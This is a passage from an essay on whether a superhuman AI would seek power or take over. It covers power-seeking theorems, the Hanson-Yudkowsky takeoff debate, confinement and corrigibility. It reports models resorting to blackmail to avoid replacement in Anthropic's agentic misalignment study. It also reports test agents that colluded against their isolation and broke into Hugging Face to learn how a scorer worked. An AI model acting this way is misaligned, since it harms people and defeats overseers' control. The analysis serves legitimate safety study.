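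J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that machines might surpass us morally, also thought that an AI would usually do better by trading than by trying to become a world power alone. Alone, it would have to outpace the whole world economy, but it could get richer by specialising and selling its services. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) calls this one of the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeover, and adds that people who crave power generally go to Wall Street or Silicon Valley rather than plan world domination on their own. The essay allows that an AI, unlike these people, might be able to devise a strategy that no human has thought of, or spread copies of itself across the internet. A good way to spread would be to become a product that many people wanted to install. The AI would then begin by trading, and people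 could infer little from its conduct at that stage about what it would do later.

Whether an AI would gain by attacking people rather than trading with them depends on its chance of winning and on how much it wants. Suppose it can get 60 units of a resource by trading, while attacking would get it all 100 units if it won and nothing if it lost. An AI that values every unit equally should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. An AI that has a use for only 10 units gains nothing by attacking at any odds, since trade already gives it all it wants.

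The further the first superhuman AI pulled ahead of people, the better its chance of winning a conflict with them would be, and the less they would have to offer it. If its aim were open-ended, like calculating the digits of pi, no number of digits would be enough. Bostrom imagines that promoting human welfare happens to be the best way for such an AI to get more digits. It would cooperate, perhaps for years. Once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", without any change in its aim. It would treat people as a possible threat, because they might switch it off, and as a supply of matter.

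People can influence both figures in the calculation. Developers can favor AIs with limited tasks and avoid giving any one system enough power to win. The argument for expecting conflict is therefore much stronger for a single machine with unlimited aims and no equals than for AIs in general.

### The junction

So far the argument rests on examples, and a critic can always answer with other examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to strengthen it by asking what share of all possible goals would favour avoiding shutdown.

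A simplified version of their argument uses a fork in a road. If the AI turns left, it is shut down. If it turns right, it reaches a junction where it can go on to A, B or C. It stays for good wherever it ends up, and it is patient enough that only the value of its final state matters to it. Because we do not know its goal, we draw a value for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible.

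Each of the four end states is then equally likely to have the highest value. One is shutdown and the other three lie beyond the junction, so an AI that always heads for the best state will turn right with a probability of 75 per cent, although nobody has given it a wish to survive. With nine places beyond the junction the probability would be 90 per cent, and with 99 it would be 99 per cent.

The result holds even if the values are not drawn at random. Any four different numbers, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The largest number falls on shutdown in six of these and beyond the junction in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general theorem of this type, which covers any reward function (a rule that gives each state a number) and all the ways of shuffling its numbers among the states. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another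 set, then, under certain conditions, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

They also define "power" precisely. The power of a position is roughly the value of the best result an agent could reach from it, averaged over a range of goals. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because an agent there has to accept whatever value it finds. The junction has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three draws. Turning right is power-seeking in this technical sense, which doesn't require a desire to dominate.

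The paper uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. It keeps the maze and the ghosts but drops the usual score and considers every other way of scoring the game. Being caught leads at once to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach. Most ways of scoring the game therefore make it best for the player to avoid the ghosts, even though very few of them resemble the usual score.

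This argument depends on the agent being patient. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with the junction itself, not with the places beyond it, and would be as likely to turn left as right. The theorem about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run.

### What the count leaves out

An AI's makers do not choose its aims at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply only that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage power-seeking. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments, that training is not a random choice, applies here too. The share of trained AIs that turn right may therefore differ from the share of possible goals that favour turning right. If the makers reliably give shutdown the highest value whenever they ask for it, the AI will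 turn left every time, even though such goals are a minority.

A defender of the theorem can reply that makers do not specify everything. They may reward an AI for finishing its work and never consider what value shutdown should have. But this argument no longer depends on goals being random. Work takes time, so an AI that learns to value finished work will tend to achieve less of what it values if someone stops it halfway. The tasks people want machines to do are therefore a reason to expect some resistance to interruption, and I would give this more weight than any count of possible goals.

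Real systems also fall well short of optimal play. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to procedures that are merely "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting can switch their choice from one outcome to another. One toy procedure has a setting from 1 to 6 and picks outcome A if the setting is 1 and outcome B otherwise. It has no plans or goals, yet five of its six settings lead to B. A second procedure picks A at every setting, so it is not retargetable and the theorem does not cover it. An AI that accepted shutdown whatever other task its makers gave it would be like this second procedure.

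Turner (2022) went further in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, writing that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". This assumes that an actual AI's goal resembles a typical possible goal, which the theorems do not prove. Turner later came to consider the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment.

The example also includes no people. An AI that turns right has kept its options open, but it has not yet attacked anyone, and it might avoid shutdown by being so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far such theorems bear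 on the risk from real AI.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random goals, and asks how much follows from that. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires.

Gallow begins by arguing that even if having great resources would help Sia, she might not try to get them. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Some people answer that the costs would be lower for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so this answer already assumes something about what Sia wants. For example, if her sole desire is to bring you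 a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay her.

Gallow then proves that in any single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the example of the fork, where turning right beats shutdown three times in four, because there the AI makes a second choice. When it reaches the junction, it can pick whichever of A, B or C suits it best. If a lottery determined where it went instead, turning right would be better than shutdown only half the time (given values spread symmetrically about their average, as Gallow assumes).

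Gallow finds the same effect in a game of his own. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If Sia's desires are random, Sia will usually prefer to wait on the first day, because only one prize is available then and the best is probably still to come. He concludes that Sia would be biased towards choices that lead to more choices.

She would also have some bias towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or swap them for new desires that are certain to make her choose the first prize. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two possible futures instead of the single future that swapping would bring. If the values of all three futures are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times in three. The only other bias Gallow finds is a mild preference for acts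 that leave less to chance.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that none of this amounts to a desire to survive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so random desires tend to favour it. Gallow adds that a bias can make an act more likely without making it likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the biases he found support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best.

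This is a strong reply to the argument that random goals would lead to disaster. But the roulette example also shows how odd random goals are. They are as likely to value Sia's death as her survival, and no company would train an AI to have them. Companies want systems that finish long tasks, and more time, computing power and access nearly always help with that. They also train those systems to respect limits, which discourages them from seeking more. Neither Turner's theorem nor Gallow's can show which influence will prevail when the task and the limits conflict, and Gallow himself calls for more empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to have.

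### Blackmail in an invented office

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models from several companies in such a conflict. In the best-known scenario, the model manages email for a fictional firm and has instructions to pursue a harmless-sounding goal, such as advancing American industry. The firm's messages reveal that an executive intends to replace the model later that day and that he is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the model can send email without approval.

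| Model | Runs in which it resorted to blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Other models resorted to blackmail much less often. In an adapted version of the scenario, Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12 per cent of runs, OpenAI's o3 in 9 per cent and its o4-mini in 1 per cent. When the researchers varied the story, the threat of replacement alone led to some blackmail, even when the firm's plans did not conflict with the model's goal. When they removed both the threat and the conflict, the blackmail practically stopped.

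Omohundro and Bostrom would predict this pattern, since the models did harm when it would help them stay in operation or protect their goal. Critics often complain that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The researchers had ruled out most of the less harmful options and had put the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of messages. Any reader of fiction would guess that the affair was there to be used for blackmail. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the influence of such stories, Claude may have been acting out a role more than protecting a goal.

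To find out whether the models believed the scenario was real, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised the scenario as fictional. The model may still have been imitating a character from stories, since a model can do this without saying so.

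The blackmail most resembles indifference among the kinds of hostility described earlier. The models used the executive's secret as a means, and nothing in the set-up gave them a reason to want him to suffer. The blackmail was also very far from a takeover. It consisted of an email or two inside a simulation, and a model that avoided shutdown this way would still have been running on somebody else's computers.

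### The attack on Hugging Face

A year later, between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

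METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

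That motive fits instrumental convergence quite well. Whatever the task, an agent that wants a high score benefits from knowing how the scorer works, and other people's computers were a way to get that knowledge. The agents had no apparent grudge against Hugging Face and were not trying to help it, so this too was indifference. The incident is better evidence than the blackmail study in one important respect, because the victim was real and nobody had written a plot that invited the crime.

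METR's finding is weaker evidence for the rest of Omohundro's list. It concerns information about a test, and does not show that the agents were trying to preserve themselves or to gather resources for their own sake. The test also examined their skill at breaking into computers, so they did not have to come up with hacking as a means, though they used it on a target outside the test. Their motive is inferred from messages and recorded reasoning, as METR's wording acknowledges.

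The attack was still a long way from a takeover. It was apparently aimed at a scoring program, it lasted about three days, and people were able to investigate it afterwards and restrict the agents. To take over, agents would need an aim that outlasted the test and the means to keep pursuing it once people had noticed. But more than half of the agents joined in even though they were meant to work alone, which is a reason to doubt that many separate AIs would keep one another in check.

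## Would the first AI allow a second try?

The attack on Hugging Face was a failure that people survived and could learn from. Most technologies became safe by learning from such failures. Steam boilers burst and early jet airliners broke up in flight, and engineers studied the wreckage and made later models safer. An optimist can expect the same of AI, and may wonder why the objection gives so much weight to the first superhuman system.

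Some people claim that a mistake in the first superhuman AI could not be corrected. They usually argue that an AI able to improve its own design would gain ability very quickly, giving it a lead no rival could close. They add that tests on weaker systems may not predict how the stronger one will behave, so its makers would discover a fault only when they could no longer correct it. The argument about tests does not depend on speed, because an AI that took ten years to surpass its makers could still have a fault that no earlier test had revealed.

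### The first critical try

In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on what he calls the "first critical try", the first time an AI operates at a level where a failure kills everyone, because nobody would be left to try again. A forum post, *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, pairs this with another item from his list, that whatever makes an AI behave well in safe conditions must keep working in dangerous ones.

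Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), combined the two points in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that the makers of an AI have to align it before it can kill them or resist being aligned. The alignment must then hold once the AI could kill them if it preferred to. People can safely run experiments only before the AI has that ability.

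In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they describe themselves as more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power and genetic engineering, among other technologies. They treat smarter-than-human AI as a special case because other technologies do not think for themselves, plot ways to escape or build still more powerful technology.

*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two space probes. One of them, NASA's Viking 1 lander, shows that a fault can disable the means of repair itself. NASA had designed the lander to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, it received an update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the only channel engineers could have used to send a correction.

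NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics very well and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky thinks the step from a safe AI to one that could kill everyone is much larger than the step from a test chamber to space. He also thinks engineers understand the inside of an AI much less well than NASA understood a valve.

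An AI also differs from a valve because it may know when it is being tested, and may behave well only while it is too weak to win. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody can learn whether a person can be trusted with a billion dollars by watching what he does with ten, since a sensible thief would return the ten.

Yudkowsky's remaining example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. In 1940, Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the French command had expected any advance to be slow, and France fell before it could build a better line. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that Germany also had only one try, and it won. Having only one try makes failure very harmful without making it likely. Another commenter asks whether a hostile AI would face the same difficulty, since it would also be attempting something for the first time. It would,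 although people who defeated one such AI might still have to deal with the next. Having to succeed on the first try therefore supports the strong form of the objection only if there are separate reasons to expect the AI to have wrong aims and act harmfully.

### How much experience carries over

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, has accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier failures. Christiano accepts that there may be a critical try but expects people to learn a great deal beforehand by ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, adds that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give their makers a chance to study the problem.

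Yudkowsky claims that people may not learn enough, and denies having said that they could learn nothing. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, and without them the Mars Observer would have failed sooner. In the discussion under the post, several participants on both sides agree that the question is how much people can learn, and note that the post doesn't settle it. Its historical analogies show that careful people with plenty of relevant experience can still fail. One critic objects that this establishes only that aligning a superintelligence could be extremely hard, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

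Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, makes a similar complaint about the book. According to the extract in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, it expected evidence and found vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, though Scott Alexander notes in *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Yudkowsky and Soares present it only as an example of how a disaster might happen. Mechanize's complaint is fair about the amount of learning, but nobody can run the decisive experiment and report the result.

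Each new model provides partial evidence, though, because it is a small test of whether good conduct carries over to a more capable system. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived more than its predecessor, so good conduct had not fully carried over, but OpenAI found the fault before releasing the model. This is the sort of learning that Christiano describes. The example would be more reassuring if OpenAI had found the fault in a model that was able and inclined to hide it.

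Critics often answer that AI improves gradually, so there will be no moment when everything changes. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* replies, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Gradual progress doesn't remove that need, but it could still help, since each system would differ only a little from one people had already tested.

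How much gradual progress helps depends on whether the AI's behaviour changes as gradually as its ability. The AI described earlier, which could trade for 60 units of a resource or fight for all 100, switches from trade to attack as soon as its chance of winning passes 60 per cent. Its makers might test it at every stage, see good behaviour and a slight gain in skill each time, and have no warning of the change.

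In the same example, a warning might come if the AI expects its makers to replace it soon with a stronger one that has other goals, so that trading would bring it nothing. An attack with only a 10 per cent chance of success would then be worth 10 units on average, more than the AI would get by trading. A commenter in the same discussion accepts that such desperate early attempts could happen and that most would fail and alert people, but adds that an AI with a 95 per cent chance of success would still be in a new situation. An AI may also reveal its faults early if they are not part of a plan. A careless or confused system fails in ways that people can see and often survive, so the chance of a warning depends heavily on how likely a badly aligned AI is to be a patient schemer.

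### The first system or the fiftieth

The first superhuman AI is not necessarily the most dangerous, even if a single failure could be fatal, because later ones could kill everyone too. Suppose people build fifty such systems in turn, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster. The chance of getting through all fifty is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 39 per cent, of which the first system contributes one percentage point.

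Now suppose the first system carries a 10 per cent risk, and each later system carries half the risk of the one before because its makers have learned from the earlier ones. The chance of getting through them all safely is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which levels off at about 81 per cent.

| Systems built | Chance of disaster so far, constant 1% risk | Chance of disaster so far, 10% risk that halves each time |
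|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 50 | 39% | 19% |

If each system carries half the risk of the one before, more than half of the total risk comes from the first system and nearly all of it from the first five, so it makes sense to concentrate on the first AI. If the risk is constant, the greater danger is that people go on building such systems indefinitely. The total under constant risk is lower at first, but by the twenty-first system it is higher than the total under halving risks.

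The total risk stays limited only if learning is fairly quick. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that the risk from each new system must fall faster than one divided by the number of systems built. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 for the first system, 1 in 101 for the second, 1 in 102 for the third, and so on. Each system is safer than the last, yet the chance of a disaster reaches 50 per cent after 99 systems and approaches certainty if building never stops.

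The halving example also assumes that each system resembles the last closely enough for the lessons to apply. Another commenter suggests that a try counts as a first try to the extent that it differs from all the previous ones put together. By that measure, a second superhuman AI built on a new design, or far more capable than the first, could be another first try, and the risk could jump back up. The first AI might help people with its successors, but only if they had succeeded in aligning it.

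### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The most thorough debate over whether one AI would leave everyone else behind took place on a blog in late 2008, between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate in 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very fast.

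In the scenario Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team has a few deep insights and builds an AI that can rewrite its own program. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next. He saw no reason for this process to stall near the human level, because the human brain evolved with obvious flaws. Scientists spend most of their time on false leads, mistaken ideas they are attached to, and breaks. He thought that removing this waste would by itself speed up the mental part of research at least a thousandfold.

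He expected the growth to look fast to people because machines work on a faster timescale. A processor that runs two billion steps a second gets through about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. Nothing about the process itself is a reason to expect it to take decades rather than days. But he said his argument would hold just as well if the growth took two years.

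Hanson began by asking his readers to imagine an investment proposal from a company called UberTool. The company plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and become productive enough to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest thing to a real UberTool was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. These ideas were decades ahead of their time, but they did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually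 come from a big community of builders and users.

Hanson also distrusted the mathematics of runaway growth. He argued that anyone can pick two things that speed each other up, ignore everything else, and derive growth that accelerates to infinity. In a real economy dozens of factors affect one another, many of them slow growth down, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. He estimated that an AI would have to multiply its capacity by more than 10<sup>20</sup> to go from less than one human being to more than the whole world. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect all of this to happen in a week. The AI might take years to reach the critical point, and would then need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could design molecular machinery, which would provide the rest of the increase. Hanson compared noticing the brain's flaws to noticing that a car's bumper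 is too heavy, which he could do without having any idea how to make a car.

Hanson based his case for a more even spread of power on the three great accelerations in history: the appearance of human beings, farming and industry. Human beings displaced their nearest rivals almost completely. Early farmers spread across new land, but he estimated that about half of the change came from neighbours who copied them. The Industrial Revolution gave Britain a head start, but Britain did not take over the world, because it needed trading partners and others could copy its machines. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates the view with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, where each invention gave other people something to build on. Hanson thought the leader's advantage had shrunk over time because information leaks more easily.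 Yudkowsky replied that AI projects were more like separate species, because they wrote their own code and used little of what other projects had learned.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about something. Large companies train the leading systems of 2026 in enormous data centres, not in a basement, on what millions of people have written. This fits Hanson's belief that a mind needs a great deal of content as well as a clever design. Rivals learn from one another's papers, products and former employees, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another. But one general method of learning has replaced many systems that specialists had built for particular tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general insights. He has since said that this sort of AI improved faster than he had argued to Hanson that it would.

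Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the length of their debate suggests. In 2011 Hanson said that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on the problem. He therefore accepted the weak form of the Frankenstein objection and rejected only the strong form.

### Caplan's verdict

Caplan, who teaches economics at the same university as Hanson, judged in 2016 that Hanson had won. He agreed with Yudkowsky that an indifferent AI could be dangerous, and even that it would hide its intentions until it was sure of victory. But he saw no reason to think that rapid gains or large differences in ability were plausible. He said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years, before his younger son was old enough to drive.

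The verdict comes with little argument, and the remark about cars concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not how fast it would improve after that. (Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.) Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in a comment on the post. He said that nobody had good knowledge of when it would arrive, and noted that Enrico Fermi had put useful nuclear power fifty years away two years before he built the first reactor. He was much more definite about what would follow, and said that if an AI could pass as human in an hour of unrestricted questioning that covered every human ability, he would be "pretty shocked" to find life going on as usual two years later. This is one of the few predictions in the debate that events could clearly refute, although the test is so strict that people will argue about whether a system has passed it.

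Caplan did worry about one kind of hostile AI, the kind governments build on purpose, but found it no more frightening than the hostile governments that already exist. He thought AI might even make nuclear politics a little safer, because so much of the danger comes from human error and passion. His argument assumes that the AI would stay under its government's control, which is the point in dispute.

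### Does the loop sustain itself?

Much of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about how much each round of research by AIs improves their ability compared with the round before. Suppose the first round raises it by one unit, and each later round gains a fixed multiple of the previous gain. If the multiple is 0.5, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds two units. If it is 0.9, the total never exceeds ten. If it is 1.1, the total reaches 16 units after ten rounds and about 1,160 after fifty. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the multiple to stay above 1 for a long time. Hanson objects that ideas get harder to find and other things run short, which pushes the multiple down.

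In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a company has an incentive to rate its own product highly.

The figure is also a weaker guide to speed than it might appear. Even if machines did that 26 per cent of the work instantly, while the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 50 per cent it would go twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes when machines take over the last human tasks. Both sceptics and believers in takeoff should therefore expect a modest effect today, so seeing one gives little support to either view.

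AIs could do all of the research and each advance could still take more work than the last, so the share of research they lead does not show how fast AI will improve. Experiments take computing power, and faster thinking does not get a chip factory built sooner. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a main reason to expect a slow transition that spreads through society. It adds that nearly all past innovations in AI were small steps, that more data often improves a system more than a better algorithm does, and that knowledge is now so specialised that a small group can hardly get far ahead in every field at once.

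This last obstacle may be weaker than it was when the essay appeared in 2014. A small group of people cannot include a specialist in everything, but a single language model is trained on the literature of every field, and its owner can run thousands of copies. Language models can also be used for safety research, as Chen and colleagues found when they used Claude to repair faults in other models. If AI development accelerated, there would be less time for alignment research, but not necessarily less of it would get done.

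### Many AIs that check one another

If progress is gradual and spread among many developers, several systems may reach superhuman ability at about the same time, and an optimist can hope that the others would stop any one that turned on people. One of Caplan's readers imagined an Interpol of AIs that would hunt down dangerous members of their own society. Another replied that humans have no Interpol to protect squirrels, suggesting that AIs might not protect humans either.

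The weak point in this hope is that although powerful agents often restrain one another, they do it to protect their own interests. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would strike bargains that left no gains unclaimed between them, and that if none of them cared about people, those bargains would not include sparing the Earth. Similarly, great powers may sign a treaty to avoid a war that would be bad for each of them, and still divide up a small country under its terms.

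That conclusion depends on none of the AIs caring about people, and part of the case for having many AIs is that some of them probably would. One well-aligned system among ten equally strong rivals could insist on human survival as a condition of cooperating, and people need so little of the universe that the others might well agree. But the ten may not be independent. Companies train their models by similar methods on much the same text, and a single company may run millions of copies of one model, so a flaw in the method could appear in all of them at once. Separate AIs may also work together, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

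Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* connects the critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they tried. That advantage could belong to a single AI acting alone, to a group that could succeed by acting together, or to many AIs that each take a little power for themselves without any agreement. Hanson's case counts against the first possibility but has less force against the other two, and a gradual transition in which AIs run more and more of the economy might make those two more likely.

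A balance among AIs might not last either. According to the essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a slow transition would produce one for a while, but a single power would probably emerge in the end. Human rulers have to worry that their followers will rebel, but a computer could reprogram its servants to want to obey, so it would be hard to overthrow from within. The essay also argues that a takeover would not require a sudden leap, since an AI of only human ability that had spread copies of itself across the internet might be able to seize vital infrastructure.

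The United States, however, was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. The essay takes this as a reason to think that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence might also hold back, though it could instead use the technology to watch and control its rivals. But the US government was run by people, many of whom would have been horrified by such an attack, so its restraint is little evidence of what an AI indifferent to its victims would do.

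### People who join the machines

Kurzweil has a different reason to doubt that people will face a superhuman AI separate from themselves. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its 2024 sequel, he predicts that people will connect their brains to computers, using tiny machines in the bloodstream, and will do more and more of their thinking in the artificial part. On this view, the superhuman minds will be our own, so there is little question of whether they will share our aims.

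Vinge had recommended a similar path in 1993 under the name "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building an AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced the human brain. In a sense, he thought, it had already begun, and he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could get top marks in any written intelligence test. The projects he suggested ranged from teams of people and computers at chess tournaments to direct links with the nervous system. A link that carried only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

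Chess has since given some idea of how such partnerships develop. For several years after 1998, strong players with computers could beat computers playing alone. The programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little or nothing. If other kinds of thinking go the same way, the human part of a merged mind would mostly slow it down, and its owner would be under pressure to rely on the machine part. That part would then need good aims of its own, so the alignment problem would remain within the merged mind.

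A merger between humans and AI might also come too late to protect against the first superhuman AI. Brain implants have to go through years of surgery and clinical trials, while companies can retrain a language model in months.

Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that he could not. He feared that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also led humans to see competition as deadly, even now that losers can copy the winners and join them. The argument that a machine would have no instinct for revenge or rank does not apply to an enhanced person, who would have both instincts. Vinge thought that a creature built from nothing might be far more benign than one descended from "fang and talon".

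## Could a faulty first AI be confined or switched off?

People who think a hostile AI would be no great threat often say that its makers could simply switch it off. The mathematician Alan Turing raised this possibility in a 1951 radio talk, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). He said that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. His wording leaves open whether turning off the power would work.

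The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote that paper, thinks switching off a superintelligent AI would not work. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He answers that a superintelligence would have the same reason to stay on as Omohundro's chess robot, and would already have taken steps to prevent being switched off. He compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

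The comparison with Go understates the makers' advantage a little. Go players start with equal resources, while the makers of an AI own the building, pay for the electricity and move first. They could use that head start to confine the AI, or to build it so that it doesn't resist being stopped.

### Locking it in

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler expected superhuman AI but argued that people could confine it, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge, who reports the proposal, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine that masters who think a million times more slowly than they do have locked them in their homes with limited data access to the outside. If a master took one minute to read a message, the prisoner would have the equivalent of nearly two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a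 way out within a few years, measured in the prisoner's time.

Speed alone should not defeat the guards, because they can pause the machine after each message and spend a month studying what it wrote. But Vinge called a fast human-level mind only "weakly superhuman", and thought a strongly superhuman one would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. If the guards are in the dog's position, extra time to read the messages won't help them much.

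The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter form of confinement in a 2009 talk. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he thought simulated evolution inside a virtual world was the most plausible route to superhuman AI, and also the safest, provided there were "no red pills". (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill shows people that their world is a simulation.) The New Atlantis reports that he considered it impractical to build constraints into the AIs themselves, because they would be so hard to predict, and that he preferred ongoing control, with people monitoring each new intelligence.

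But monitoring lets information out. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers accepted that a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless, because we would learn nothing from it. Any system we do learn from can influence us, since we may act on what we learn. He had also become more pessimistic about confinement itself, and thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

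This dilemma is real, but how much a system influences us is a matter of degree. A simple program can check a mathematical proof line by line, whatever motives lay behind it. A new drug is harder to check, because a three-year trial cannot rule out harm that appears after thirty years. Advice on how to run an economy is harder still. The optimist promised cures and good advice as well as theorems, but confinement is safest for theorems, which are the smallest part of that promise.

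Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, list confinement among the most promising measures for the medium term, along with "Oracle AI", usually understood as a system that only answers questions. For the long term they favour giving the AI suitable values or a human-like design. This division seems reasonable, since a confined system could at least be studied for a while. Its owners would have to give up some of its usefulness, though, and companies already sell AI agents whose main attraction is that they can browse the web and run programs. Confinement can also fail with systems much weaker than a superhuman AI, as it did when supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face.

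### Corrigibility

If walls are unreliable, the makers need a machine that accepts correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define a corrigible AI by four requirements:

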